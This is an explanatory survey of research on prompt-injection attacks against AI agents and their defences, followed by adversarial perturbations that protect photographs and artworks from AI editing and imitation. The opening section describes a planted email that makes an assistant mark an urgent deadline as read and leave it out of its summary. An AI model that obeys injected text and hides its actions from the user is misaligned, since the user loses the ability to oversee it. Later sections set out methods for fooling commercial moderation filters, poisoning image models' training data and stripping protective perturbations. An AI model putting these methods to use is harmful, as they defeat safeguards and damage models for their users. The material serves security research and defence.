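The third party usually knows less than a jailbreaking user. He does not see the conversation, may not know which tools the agent has, and cannot simply try again on the same document if the first attempt fails. But he can practise on his own copy of the agent before posting anything.

Users often never open the document an agent has read, but they do read its reply, so an attacker needs to hide the attack in the reply rather than keep the change to the input small. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, therefore required most attacks in their public competition to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message. In one scenario, a planted email had to make an assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read and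 leave it out of the summary, so that the user would have no reason to check.

### How well current defences hold up

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mainly used fixed lists of old attacks or weak general-purpose searches. Nasr and colleagues argue that tests should use adaptive attackers, including humans, with plenty of computing power, and that surviving such a test still does not prove a defence robust.

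The best evidence for defences against users who jailbreak a model comes from filters around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system in which one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the model generates it. Checking the answer makes sense against a gibberish suffix because the suffix changes the prompt, but the harmful content still has to appear in the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports that in over 1,700 hours of attempts to break a newer version, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This protection did not depend on blocking many harmless requests, since the filter refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

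This was a serious test, but it was the developer's own, and it required a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, which is much harder than getting the answer to one. The result supports the claim that these filters make general-purpose jailbreaks hard to find, but does not establish how often a determined user can get a single dangerous answer.

In a prompt injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from around late 2025. They succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least some of the time. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, 200 tries at 0.5% each would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of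 ideas.

A better attacker with the same information could succeed more often than the participants in Dziemian and colleagues' study, so the results are not an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. Dziemian and colleagues call them one because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, later showed how much the attacker's ability matters by having 16 agents search together for injections in 100 scenarios, sharing notes and scores. The injected text had to make a model call an unrelated tool with the right arguments, for example to log a health reading after booking a tutoring session. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt.

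| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A developer who had tested Gemini 4 Argon only with the weaker attacker would have seen a perfect score. Robustness did improve from one Gemini model to the next, and Kurakin and colleagues report that less than 1% of attacks carried over from the human competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Almost all attacks succeeded against three open-weight models with strong scores on general benchmarks. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 41,824 attacks on agents built on 19 models,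 likewise found that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models, so the percentages in the table do not describe products in service. They chose harmless actions to test whether a model keeps to its user's instructions even when nothing looks dangerous. A model might resist more often if the action were plainly harmful. The attacking agents also received a score after each attempt, including partial credit for calling the right tool. A real attacker would have to replace this feedback with his own rehearsals. In a separate test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with the outside defences on, a version of the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. The two tests used different scenarios, attackers and budgets, so the gap between their results cannot be attributed to the defences alone.

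Developers can use the same kind of automated attacker to improve their models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model through self-play and used it to make GPT-5.6 "highly robust" to prompt injections. This is closer to what Nasr and colleagues ask for than training on a fixed list of attacks, because the attacks change as the defending model improves. But the robustness claim is OpenAI's own, and the attacking model had so far been trained less on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn conversations.

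Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely only on training the model. INFUSE found that stricter instructions were the most effective single defence it tested, though they reduced usefulness by an amount that varied between models. Safety classifiers built for chat did poorly on text planted in an agent's surroundings. Other researchers limit what an agent can do, whatever text it has read. If an email assistant cannot delete anything until the user confirms it, a planted sentence alone cannot get the user's messages deleted. It could still make the assistant leave an urgent deadline out of a summary, because that attack needs no special permission.

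## Photographs altered to resist AI editing

A woman can control a photograph of herself only until she posts it on a social network. If someone then copies it and uploads it to an image editor, she cannot see the prompt or restrict what the editor does.

Since 2020, researchers have tried to protect photographs by adding a perturbation that spoils later edits. The defender, who owns the photograph, computes the perturbation without knowing which editor or instruction the attacker will use. The attacker acts after the perturbation is added and can process the picture in any way before editing it.

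### Disrupting face editors

The early targets were GANs that change faces. Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, attacked four networks, including StarGAN, which changes features such as hair colour and apparent age, and GANimation, which changes facial expressions. Such a network takes a photograph x and a setting c, for example "blond hair", and outputs an edited picture G(x, c). The owner looks for a perturbation δ that moves the result as far as possible from the normal edit:

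maximise L(G(x + δ, c), G(x, c)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

L is a distance between the two outputs. Ruiz and colleagues counted a disruption as successful if this distance was at least 0.05, because the damage in their example pictures was very noticeable at or above that value. They reasoned that a viewer who notices the damage will distrust the picture.

When Kos and colleagues attacked autoencoders, they needed the output to be a reasonable picture of something else, and simply pushing the latent code away from its starting point usually failed to produce one. An owner who wants to ruin an edit can accept any visible damage. In tests by Ruiz and colleagues on StarGAN, pushing the output away from the normal edit produced an average distance of 1.57 from it, compared with 0.69 for steering the output towards a plain white picture and 0.34 for a black one. They also adapted the latent attack,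 applying it to each of the network's internal layers in turn. The best layer gave a distance of 0.82, against 1.37 for attacking the output in the same comparison.

With a budget of 0.05, the perturbations succeeded on every test picture for StarGAN and for two networks that edit other kinds of picture. GANimation, which repaints only selected parts of a face, was harder to disrupt. The perturbations succeeded 35% of the time at the same budget and 94% of the time when the researchers doubled it.

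The owner also doesn't know c. On GANimation, which has 80 settings for facial movements, a perturbation computed for the wrong setting succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 69% for the right one. Ruiz and colleagues then cycled through all the settings, using a different one at each step of the optimisation, and the resulting perturbation succeeded 76% of the time. They could do this only because the network offers a fixed list of edits, whereas an instruction in ordinary language can describe any edit.

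The attacker's simplest countermeasure was a light blur, which could make the perturbation useless while keeping the edit's quality good. An owner who knew the exact blur could include it in her optimisation and still succeed on 89% of pictures. If she did not know it, she could cycle through many blurs, as with the settings, and this worked against a range of blur types and strengths. The developer of an editor could also use adversarial training. That alone reduced the owner's success rate on StarGAN only from 100% to 88%, but adding a blur reduced it to 37%, even though she knew about both measures and had the network's weights.

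### Two attacks on a diffusion editor

By 2023, anyone could edit a photograph by describing the change to a free diffusion model. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) introduced PhotoGuard in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. PhotoGuard perturbs photographs to protect them against such models. They tested it on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open model that edits photographs through their latent codes. PhotoGuard can compute the perturbation in two ways.

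The encoder attack solves

minimise ‖enc(x + δ) − z_target‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where z_target may be the latent code of a plain grey image. This is the latent attack on autoencoders put to protective use. The editor starts from a code that resembles that of a grey rectangle, so it has little of the photograph to work with. It still has the prompt, however. In one example, the attacker has a photograph of two men watching tennis and asks for a picture of two men at a wedding. The edit of the protected photograph still showed two men in wedding suits, but with visual artifacts that gave away the manipulation.

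The diffusion attack aims at the finished picture instead:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the whole editor, including the prompt, and x_target is a grey image or random noise. In the wedding example, the suits disappeared as well.

The second attack needs more time and memory because f runs the denoising network many times. To find out how a pixel affects the finished picture, the optimiser has to trace the effect back through every run, keeping each run's intermediate results in memory until it has done so. Salman and colleagues used 100 denoising steps for their edits and found that the full calculation did not fit on a graphics card with 40 GB of memory, so they traced the effect through only a few steps. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, later timed both attacks on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3. The encoder attack took 8.4 seconds per picture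 and the diffusion attack took 311 seconds, 37 times as long.

Salman and colleagues measured the effect on edits by comparing 60 edits of protected photographs with the corresponding edits of the unprotected ones. The protection changed each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255. Average structural similarity was 0.58 for the encoder attack and 0.50 for the diffusion attack, compared with 0.75 for random noise of the same strength.

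These numbers show that the perturbation changes the edit, but a different edit may serve the attacker just as well. Two convincing wedding pictures can have low similarity to each other. The choice of random seed, which fixes the noise the editor adds, also favoured the photograph's owner. Salman and colleagues searched for a seed that edited the unprotected photograph realistically, then used the same seed on the protected one. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but a real attacker has only the protected picture and would search for a seed that works on it.

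An attacker can also try to remove the perturbation. Salman and colleagues acknowledged that cropping, rotating or filtering the picture might be enough, and *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reports that ordinary compression weakened the protection enough for an attacker to edit a photograph while keeping its subject. A larger perturbation survives compression better, but according to *DCT-Shield* (2025) it leaves the protected picture visibly noisy.

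Salman and colleagues wanted to make malicious editing harder, but did not claim to make it impossible, since people could already fake photographs with Photoshop. They were concerned that AI had removed the need for skill and expensive equipment. To cover future models, they proposed a policy under which developers would offer a service that protects photographs against their current models, and would train each later model to respond to the old perturbations as it would to a backdoor trigger. This would solve the problem of new models for developers who took part, but attackers could still use an open model from a developer who did not.

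### Why the protection seldom carries over

Without such cooperation, a perturbation computed on one editor has to transfer to others. In the toy encoder described earlier, thousands of tiny changes added up because each one matched the sign of its pixel's weight. If the weights in the attacker's encoder have unrelated signs, the effects of these changes mostly cancel, and the perturbation does no more than random noise would. Real encoders trained on similar pictures probably share some sensitivities, so some protection may remain. But PhotoGuard's losses do not favour perturbations that work on several encoders over those that exploit the peculiarities of one.

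A change of prompt causes a similar problem for the diffusion attack, which optimises the result of one particular edit. Gu and colleagues computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 3 with one instruction and then tested them with five others. With the original instruction, structural similarity to the unprotected edit was 0.57 for the diffusion attack and 0.67 for the encoder attack. With new instructions, the figures were 0.70 and 0.69, so the more compute-intensive diffusion attack lost its advantage. The encoder attack's score changed little because its loss does not contain a prompt.

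Researchers responded to both problems in late 2025 and 2026. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits*, describe TDAE, an addition to existing methods that looks for perturbations whose effect does not depend on exact values. Let L(δ) be the difference between the edit of the protected photograph and the normal edit. Ordinary optimisation pushes L(δ) as high as it can, and may end on a narrow peak. A different model has its peaks in slightly different places, so the same δ may fall off the side. TDAE in effect solves

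maximise L(δ) − λ · |L(δ + h·s) − L(δ)| / h

where s is the direction in which L changes fastest, h is a small step and λ is a weight. The second term is large on a steep slope, so the optimiser prefers a broad plateau, which is more likely to be high for another model too.

TDAE deals with prompts by optimising the perturbation against harder ones. At regular intervals, it adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt until the editor produces something close to the normal edit despite the protection, then continues improving the perturbation against the adjusted prompt. In an example from the paper, a perturbation computed on Stable Diffusion 3 with a method called SA failed to stop an older editor, InstructPix2Pix, from adding a lion to a picture. With TDAE added, SA blocked the edit on both models.

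*Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, instead targets cross-attention, the mechanism a diffusion editor uses to link words in the prompt to regions of the picture. The perturbation weakens these links where the edit should happen and strengthens them elsewhere, so that the editor works on the wrong region. It also increases the error in the editor's noise estimates. Because the links depend on the prompt's wording, the owner still has to guess an instruction when she computes the perturbation.

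Gu and colleagues looked for a loss that concerns the finished edit, as the diffusion attack does, without the cost of tracing it through every step. Their method, SPIN, stops after an early step and estimates the final result directly. If zₜ is the noisy latent code at that step and n̂ is the network's estimate of the noise in it, the mixing equation for diffusion models gives an estimate of the clean code:

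ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · n̂) / √aₜ

This estimate is rough but takes only one more run of the network. SPIN makes four such estimates, each with different random noise, and maximises their average distance from the code of the normal edit. The four estimates represent different ways the edit might continue, and Gu and colleagues hoped that a perturbation that spoils all of them would also spoil edits with other instructions. Computing the perturbation took 16 seconds per picture on Stable Diffusion 3.

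SPIN was tested on 500 pictures with a budget of 8 levels. Two vision-language models judged whether each edit failed to follow the instruction or was badly damaged. With new instructions, SPIN's success rate was 85% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 91% on InstructPix2Pix, compared with at most 69% and 85% for nine earlier methods.

The success rates probably overstate what the perturbations achieve, because the editor presumably fails to follow many instructions even without a perturbation. With new instructions on Stable Diffusion 3, the judges counted 64% of the edits of pictures protected by PhotoGuard's diffusion attack as failures. Yet these edits differed from normal edits by about as much as edits of pictures with random noise did under the original instruction. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for more similar pictures, was 20.2 decibels for the protected pictures and 20.8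 for the noisy ones. SPIN's lead over the earlier methods does not depend on the judges, since its edits also differed most from the normal ones, at 14.0 decibels. Gu and colleagues' results show that the protection carries over to new instructions. But they worked with the weights of two open editors, so the results do not show that it also carries over to a commercial editor whose weights are private.

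### A photograph that the service refuses

Many owners are most concerned about commercial editors, which produce better pictures than open ones and need no technical skill. An owner could in principle estimate gradients by querying such a service, but each call takes 15 to 30 seconds. A thousand calls would take four to eight hours, and the search may need many thousands. Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) put the cost at over $50 per picture in *MIRAGE*.

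MIRAGE instead targets the safety filter that the major services run on uploaded pictures. These services refuse to edit anything that appears to break their rules, so MIRAGE perturbs an innocent photograph to make the filter mistake it for prohibited content. The owner no longer needs to know how the editor generates pictures, because the perturbation only has to fool a classifier, and researchers already had good methods for making such attacks transfer between models. Different companies also prohibit much the same things, so their filters may well respond to similar features.

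In this threat model, the photograph's owner succeeds if the service refuses to return an edited picture. The owner does not know which commercial service the attacker will use, and neither knows more about the services than the companies have published. The owner can run any open model. The attacker can process the photograph before uploading it, but Nasery and colleagues assume he does not change the text prompt or any reference images to avoid a refusal.

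Since the filters themselves are secret, MIRAGE attacks eight open models in their place. Most of them resemble CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into embeddings in such a way that a picture and a fitting caption end up close together. The others are DINOv2, which handles only pictures, and ShieldGemma 2, an open moderation model. Nasery and colleagues read the services' terms of use to find out what all three prohibit, and collected a set T of five pictures and three texts representing sexually explicit content. For an embedding model Fᵢ, the score of the perturbed photograph is its average similarity to this set:

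φᵢ(x + δ) = average over y in T of cos(Fᵢ(x + δ), Fᵢ(y))

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For the moderation model, φᵢ is simply the score it gives for unsafe content. The optimiser then solves

maximise Σᵢ φᵢ(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A perturbation that fools all eight models is more likely to exploit a weakness that an unknown filter shares with them. With changes limited to 8 levels, using eight models instead of four raised the refusal rate on xAI's Grok from 52% to 75%, though most of the gain came from the first two models added.

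The open models accept only small pictures, typically 224 or 336 pixels across, so optimising on a shrunken copy alone misses much of the detail in a high-resolution photograph. MIRAGE therefore scores both the shrunken copy and 16 random patches at full resolution. Without the patches, the refusal rate on Grok at the same budget was only 17%. The optimiser also crops, blurs, flips and compresses the picture at random so that the perturbation survives such changes. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels took 15 minutes on one graphics card with 5,000 steps.

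Nasery and colleagues tested 148 pictures on editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June 2026, with a perturbation budget of 16 levels. They computed the earlier protections on FLUX.2 Klein, a recent open editor. BlurGuard, a 2025 method, shapes the perturbation to make it harder to remove. Square Attack is a query-based search that they aimed at OpenAI's public moderation service. The table gives success rates in percent.

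| Method | OpenAI GPT-Image-2 | Google Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | xAI Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 100.0 | 88.5 | 94.0 |
| TDAE | 14.2 | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 12.8 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| BlurGuard | 9.5 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 7.4 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| Square Attack | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Success means a refusal for MIRAGE and Square Attack, and a failed edit, as judged by a vision-language model, for the other methods. Even the low success rates for those other methods may be too high, because the services sometimes returned good pictures that did not follow the instruction. Refusals were rare for pictures perturbed by Square Attack, so the services would probably not have refused many of these photographs anyway. Weak perturbations do not explain the transfer failure, since the paper's examples show that PhotoGuard and TDAE did damage edits on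 the open model used to compute the perturbations.

High refusal rates require larger perturbations, which reduce image quality. On 48 photographs of people, all three services refused every picture at a budget of 16 levels, between 75% and 90% at 8 levels, and between 17% and 50% at 4 levels. Nasery and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible, but they also write that larger budgets leave visible artifacts, and their main results use the largest budget they tested. If Google's editor also refused all 48 photographs of people in the main test, it must have refused only about 83 of the 100 other pictures. It may be easier to perturb a picture towards sexually explicit content when it already shows a person, and these are the photographs that owners are most likely to want to protect.

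### Weak and strong attackers

Nasery and colleagues then let the attacker process the 48 photographs of people. A weak attacker uses only ordinary image operations, while a strong attacker can also run open models on their own computer. The table shows how often each service still refused, in percent.

| What the attacker does to the photograph | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurs it, compresses it, halves its size or takes a screenshot | 100 | 100 | 100 |
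| Evens out the brightness levels | 94 | 88 | 83 |
| Photographs it on a screen (simulated) | 92 | 83 | 88 |
| Converts it to greyscale | 90 | 77 | 85 |
| Crops it to a square, then adjusts contrast and sharpness | 73 | 77 | 75 |
| Purifies it with an open diffusion model | 56 | 65 | 78 |
| Computes an opposing perturbation | 8 | 11 | 6 |

MIRAGE resists compression and blur better than PhotoGuard does, as expected, because its optimisation includes both. The crop weakens the protection more than any other ordinary operation, and social networks automatically make similar crops for previews. An attacker who tries a few simple operations in turn would succeed more often than the rate in any single row, since he needs only one version that the service accepts.

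The last row shows the test with the best-adapted attacker. He took four open embedding models similar to the owner's and minimised the similarity that the owner had maximised. He needed 2,000 steps, compared with the owner's 5,000. His changes damaged some pictures. If edits that no longer showed the same person count as failures for him, the protection still worked for 48% of photographs on OpenAI's editor, but for less than 15% on the other two.

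A strong attacker can also avoid commercial services and edit the photograph with an open model, which may have no filter. MIRAGE offers almost no protection in that case. Nasery and colleagues tried adding a PhotoGuard-style loss for a particular open editor, and in their examples the perturbation both triggered the commercial filters and spoiled that model's edits. They reported no success rates for this preliminary test. The owner also had to know which open model the attacker would use, so PhotoGuard's transfer problem remains unsolved.

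### What the refusal depends on

Nasery and colleagues say MIRAGE protects against all editing instructions because the filter checks the photograph before editing starts. If a service does filter the picture alone, no wording can help the attacker get past that filter. But the companies do not publish how their systems reach a refusal, and the researchers also counted refusals that may have come from a check on the finished edit. A system that considers the picture and the request together might accept the same photograph with a different explanation. The main tests used one instruction per picture, and for photographs of people it was always to put the person in an office. The obvious next test is to let the attacker rephrase the request, since rewording got past many refusals by language models.

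The protection also depends on the filters staying the same. Results on Grok fluctuated considerably between early and mid-June 2026, which Nasery and colleagues attribute to possible silent updates. A company that changes its filter could unintentionally remove the protection from photographs already online, which would keep their old perturbation. The choice of prohibited content mattered too. When the perturbation targeted graphic violence instead of sexual content, with a budget of 8 levels, Google's editor refused only 2% of the photographs and OpenAI's refused 33%.

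Against this, Nasery and colleagues argue that the companies' incentives favour the owner. Producing a harmful picture can damage a company far more, through lawsuits and lost reputation, than refusing a harmless request, so it will tolerate many false alarms. That explains why filters are cautious, but a company can reduce false alarms on perturbed photographs without allowing more harmful requests, for example by adding perturbed photographs to the filter's training data. It also has a security reason to do so, because similar perturbations can be used to attack it. Nasery and colleagues cite concurrent work that uses a similar set of open models to get pictures past the moderation of commercial systems. Training a filter to ignore such perturbations would probably weaken MIRAGE as well. It is uncertain how well this would work. Retraining StarGAN achieved little on its own, but the owner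 in that experiment could recompute her perturbation on the retrained network, which someone who has already posted her photograph cannot do.

A perturbation that blocks every edit also blocks harmless ones. The owner can keep an unprotected copy, but a relative who wants to restore the picture, or a newspaper with permission to adapt it, would be refused just as a harasser would. The method doesn't check who owns a photograph, so someone could also perturb other people's pictures before passing them on. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that SPIN could disrupt legitimate editing, and ask people to use it only on pictures they own or have authority to protect. With MIRAGE, the service's records would also show that an innocent user had uploaded what looked like sexually explicit material. If the company suspends accounts after repeated violations, people could lose their accounts for editing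 ordinary photographs.

Nasery and colleagues answer the objection that a capable attacker will get through much as Salman and colleagues did. They write that the goal is to force the attacker to spend additional resources, so that he has less reason to edit pictures without consent, and they do not claim to stop him. This fairly describes what MIRAGE does against someone who has only a commercial editor and gives up at the first refusal. The argument is weaker for anyone willing to look for a way round the protection, because the most effective processing attack took fewer optimisation steps than the protection itself. That attacker currently needs some technical skill, but he would not if somebody turned the attack into a simple program, and the owner would still need 15 minutes of computing time for every photograph.

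## Artworks altered to resist style imitation

Someone can imitate an illustrator's style without editing any of her pictures. He can download about twenty of them, train an image generator on them for less than half an hour, and use it to generate pictures of anything in her style. To prevent this, she has to alter what a model learns from her pictures before he chooses the model or training method.

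### Fine-tuning a model on one artist

An imitator can often copy the style of a famous painter such as Van Gogh by putting the painter's name in a prompt, because the model was trained on many of the painter's works. Most living artists appear too rarely in the training data for that, so imitators fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small new dataset. In the process described in *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), the imitator runs a captioning program over the artist's pictures, adds the artist's name to every caption, and continues training the model on the captioned pictures. This took 18 minutes on average on a cheap graphics card.

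The training loss is the usual one for a diffusion model:

minimise over θ: E‖n − n̂(xₜ, t, c; θ)‖²

Here θ are the model's weights, c is the caption, and n̂ is the network's estimate of the noise n in the picture xₜ. Since the artist's name is in every caption, the model learns to associate it with whatever the pictures have in common. Imitators usually leave the encoder unchanged, so an artist who can change the latent code of her painting can change what the model learns from it.

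Protecting an artist's style from imitation is harder than protecting a photograph from editing because the imitator fine-tunes a model on the altered artworks. Editing leaves the model's weights fixed, but fine-tuning changes them in response to the perturbation, which may then stop working. The imitation also depicts something the artist never painted, so there is no normal edit to compare it with, and its success depends on whether people think it looks like her work.

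### Glaze: moving a painting towards another style

Glaze is a free program that artists run on their own computers. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released it in March 2023. Their threat model assumes the attacker has the weights of a generic model, plenty of computing power and knowledge of how Glaze works. It assumes the artist has a laptop and an open encoder, which may differ from the attacker's.

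PhotoGuard can pull a photograph's whole code towards that of a grey rectangle. Shan and colleagues argue that this wastes the perturbation budget when the aim is to hide a style, because much of the code describes what the picture shows and where. The artist can let a model learn that she paints horses, as long as it does not learn how she paints them. But nobody knows which parts of the code carry style, so Glaze finds them by example. It picks a target style T at random from those moderately far from the artist's own, and uses an image model to repaint her artwork x in that style with the same subject and layout. Writing Ω(x, T) for the repainted version, Glaze then solves

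minimise ‖enc(x + δ) − enc(Ω(x, T))‖₂² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

The first term is the latent attack on autoencoders, with Ω(x, T) as the target. Since x and Ω(x, T) show the same things, their codes differ mainly in style, so the perturbation mostly changes the encoded style. LPIPS estimates how different the altered picture looks to a person, and the second term, with weight α, adds a penalty only when this estimate exceeds the budget p. A model fine-tuned on such pictures should associate the artist's name with a blend of her style and the target style.

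Shan and colleagues surveyed more than 1,100 artists about Glaze. Raters saw four imitations beside four originals and judged how well the protection had worked. For imitations made with Stable Diffusion, Glaze with a perturbation budget of p = 0.05 raised the share of ratings that called the protection successful from 4–5% to 93–94%. At that budget, 92% of the artists were willing to post the altered picture instead of the original. The success rate stayed above 90% when artist and imitator used different encoders, and was 87% when only a quarter of the training pictures were perturbed. It stayed above 85% against noise, compression and retraining the encoder on Glaze's outputs.

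The scoring of countermeasures favoured Glaze because raters counted an ugly imitation as a success for the artist. Several countermeasures damaged the imitations, so Glaze's score could stay high even if they weakened the perturbation. The test with partly protected portfolios also assumed that the imitator trains on everything they find, but a real imitator could leave out whatever the artist posted after March 2023. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that imitators can copy established artists from older work alone.

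### Mist and Anti-DreamBooth: attacking the training loss

Glaze attacks only the encoder. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, also attack the network that estimates the noise:

maximise w · E‖n − n̂(x′ₜ, t)‖² − ‖enc(x + δ) − enc(y)‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first term is the model's own training loss on the altered picture, where x′ₜ is the noisy version of that picture. Raising this loss makes the picture hard for the model to represent. The second term pulls the altered picture's code towards that of a target picture y, and w sets the balance between the two terms. Mist's default target is a dense pattern that repeats the word "MIST", rather than a style chosen for each artist. This pattern worked much better than a plain black picture.

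Liang and Wu wanted one perturbation to work against several ways of imitating a style, but the two terms suited different methods. Raising the training loss worked best against textual inversion, in which the imitator searches for a new word embedding that brings out the style, without changing the model's weights. It was less effective when the imitator retrained the weights, where the encoder term did better.

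Liang and Wu marked their paper on Mist as unfinished and tested mainly paintings by Van Gogh. One of their scores is precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble the originals. When the imitator retrained the model's weights, Mist's default setting cut precision from 0.88 to 0.10. When the imitator first cropped the pictures and enlarged them again, precision was 0.72. Liang and Wu write that Mist remains effective after this treatment, but by this score it had lost most of its protective effect.

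Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, took the effect of training into account directly. They wanted to protect people from DreamBooth, a form of fine-tuning that can learn someone's face from a few photographs. With L as the error in the noise estimate, the problem has two levels:

maximise over δ: L(θ*, x) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ η, where θ* minimises L(θ, x + δ)

The owner looks for perturbations that make a model trained on the altered photographs bad at reconstructing the clean ones. An exact solution would need a complete training run for every candidate δ, so Van Le and colleagues alternate between short steps:

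1. Copy the current model and train the copy briefly on clean photographs of the person.
2. Use PGD to find perturbations that raise the copy's loss on the photographs to be published.
3. Train the current model on these altered photographs, then return to step 1.

After the first round, the optimiser is working against a model that has already trained on earlier versions of the perturbation.

On photographs of 50 people from one dataset, this raised the share of generated pictures with no detectable face from 7% to 63%. On a second dataset, the share rose only from 10% to 31%. The method depended heavily on altering every photograph: when three of the four training photographs were clean, the share in the first dataset was 8%, about the same as with no protection. Glaze still got a rating of 87% from a panel of artists with the same proportion of clean pictures. Artists' ratings and face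 detection measure different things, but the gap is a reason to treat Glaze's figure with caution. Ordinary compression also reduced the 63% to 19% or less. Van Le and colleagues call this a slight weakening because the pictures still scored poorly on an automatic measure of image quality.

### Nightshade: damaging the model itself

These three tools assume that the perturbed pictures are in a small training set made up largely of one person's work. They do little against a company that trains a general model on hundreds of millions of pictures. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), from the same Chicago group, presents a tool designed to damage such a model for everyone who uses it.

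Poisoning a model's training data works because only a small part of a large dataset concerns any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of nouns each appear in fewer than 240,000 captions. To change what a model draws for "dog", the poisoned pictures only have to outweigh the other dog pictures, not the rest of the dataset.

To poison "dog", Nightshade first picks an unrelated concept, say "cat", and has a model generate typical cat pictures. It then takes a real photograph x of a dog, with a caption that calls it a dog, and a generated cat picture xₐ, and solves

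minimise ‖enc(x + δ) − enc(xₐ)‖₂² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

The formula differs from Glaze's only in its target. A person checking the dataset sees a dog with a fitting caption, while the model trains on a latent code close to a cat's, paired with the word "dog". Generated cat images make good targets because they resemble one another, so the poisoned examples all push the weights in much the same direction, whereas real dog pictures vary so much that their effects partly cancel.

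Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing models with 100,000 new pictures each. About 100 poisoned pictures per concept were enough to make the models draw the wrong thing most of the time. The damage spread to related words such as "puppy" and "husky", so rewording the prompt did not avoid it. One model poisoned with 500 pictures still drew the wrong thing 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL scored worse overall than a GAN from 2017.

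The figure of 100 depends on the size of these tests. For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean ones and averaged 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. About 620,000 pictures in LAION-Aesthetic, roughly 0.1% of the dataset, relate to dragons. If the same ratio held for a model trained on the whole dataset, poisoning "dragon" would take more than 12,000 pictures. A rarer term, such as a little-known artist's name, would take far fewer. The test with 250 concepts used 25,000 poisoned pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones, a proportion artists are very unlikely to reach in a dataset collected from the whole web.

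The artist who uses Nightshade is the defender here, although Shan and colleagues call her the attacker. She is defending her work against a company that ignores her request not to train on it. The poisoning also affects the model's users, who may ask for a dog and get a cat.

Nightshade is meant as a deterrent. A company can ignore an opt-out list without penalty, but poisoned pictures would make ignoring it risky. Shan and colleagues add that even a perfect detector of poisoned pictures would serve the artists, because a company that discards every poisoned picture is no longer training on their work. This holds only if the company discards the pictures rather than cleaning them and training on them anyway. Shan and colleagues tested defences that filter the data or rewrite the captions, but none that try to remove the perturbation from the pictures.

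### An independent test

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth against an imitator with ordinary tools. They perturbed 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, at each protection tool's strongest setting. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the pictures with a standard public script. Each fine-tuned model generated images of ten subjects.

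Paid online raters compared each result with a picture from a model trained on the unprotected originals. Five raters judged each pair, once for quality and once for how well the picture matched the artist's style. The score is the percentage of raters who preferred the imitation made from protected work. A score of 50 means the protection made no difference on average, and a score near 0 means it worked very well.

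The imitator could process the pictures before training by adding random noise, purifying them with a diffusion model, or adding noise and then running an upscaling model. A fourth, more elaborate method used the weights of the model's encoder. The table gives average scores for quality and style.

| Method | Glaze: quality, style | Mist: quality, style | Anti-DreamBooth: quality, style |
|---|---|---|---|
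| No processing | 22, 31 | 9, 19 | 12, 22 |
| Random noise | 30, 35 | 21, 35 | 21, 31 |
| Diffusion purification | 32, 38 | 36, 37 | 27, 31 |
| Method using the encoder's weights | 35, 28 | 37, 32 | 32, 29 |
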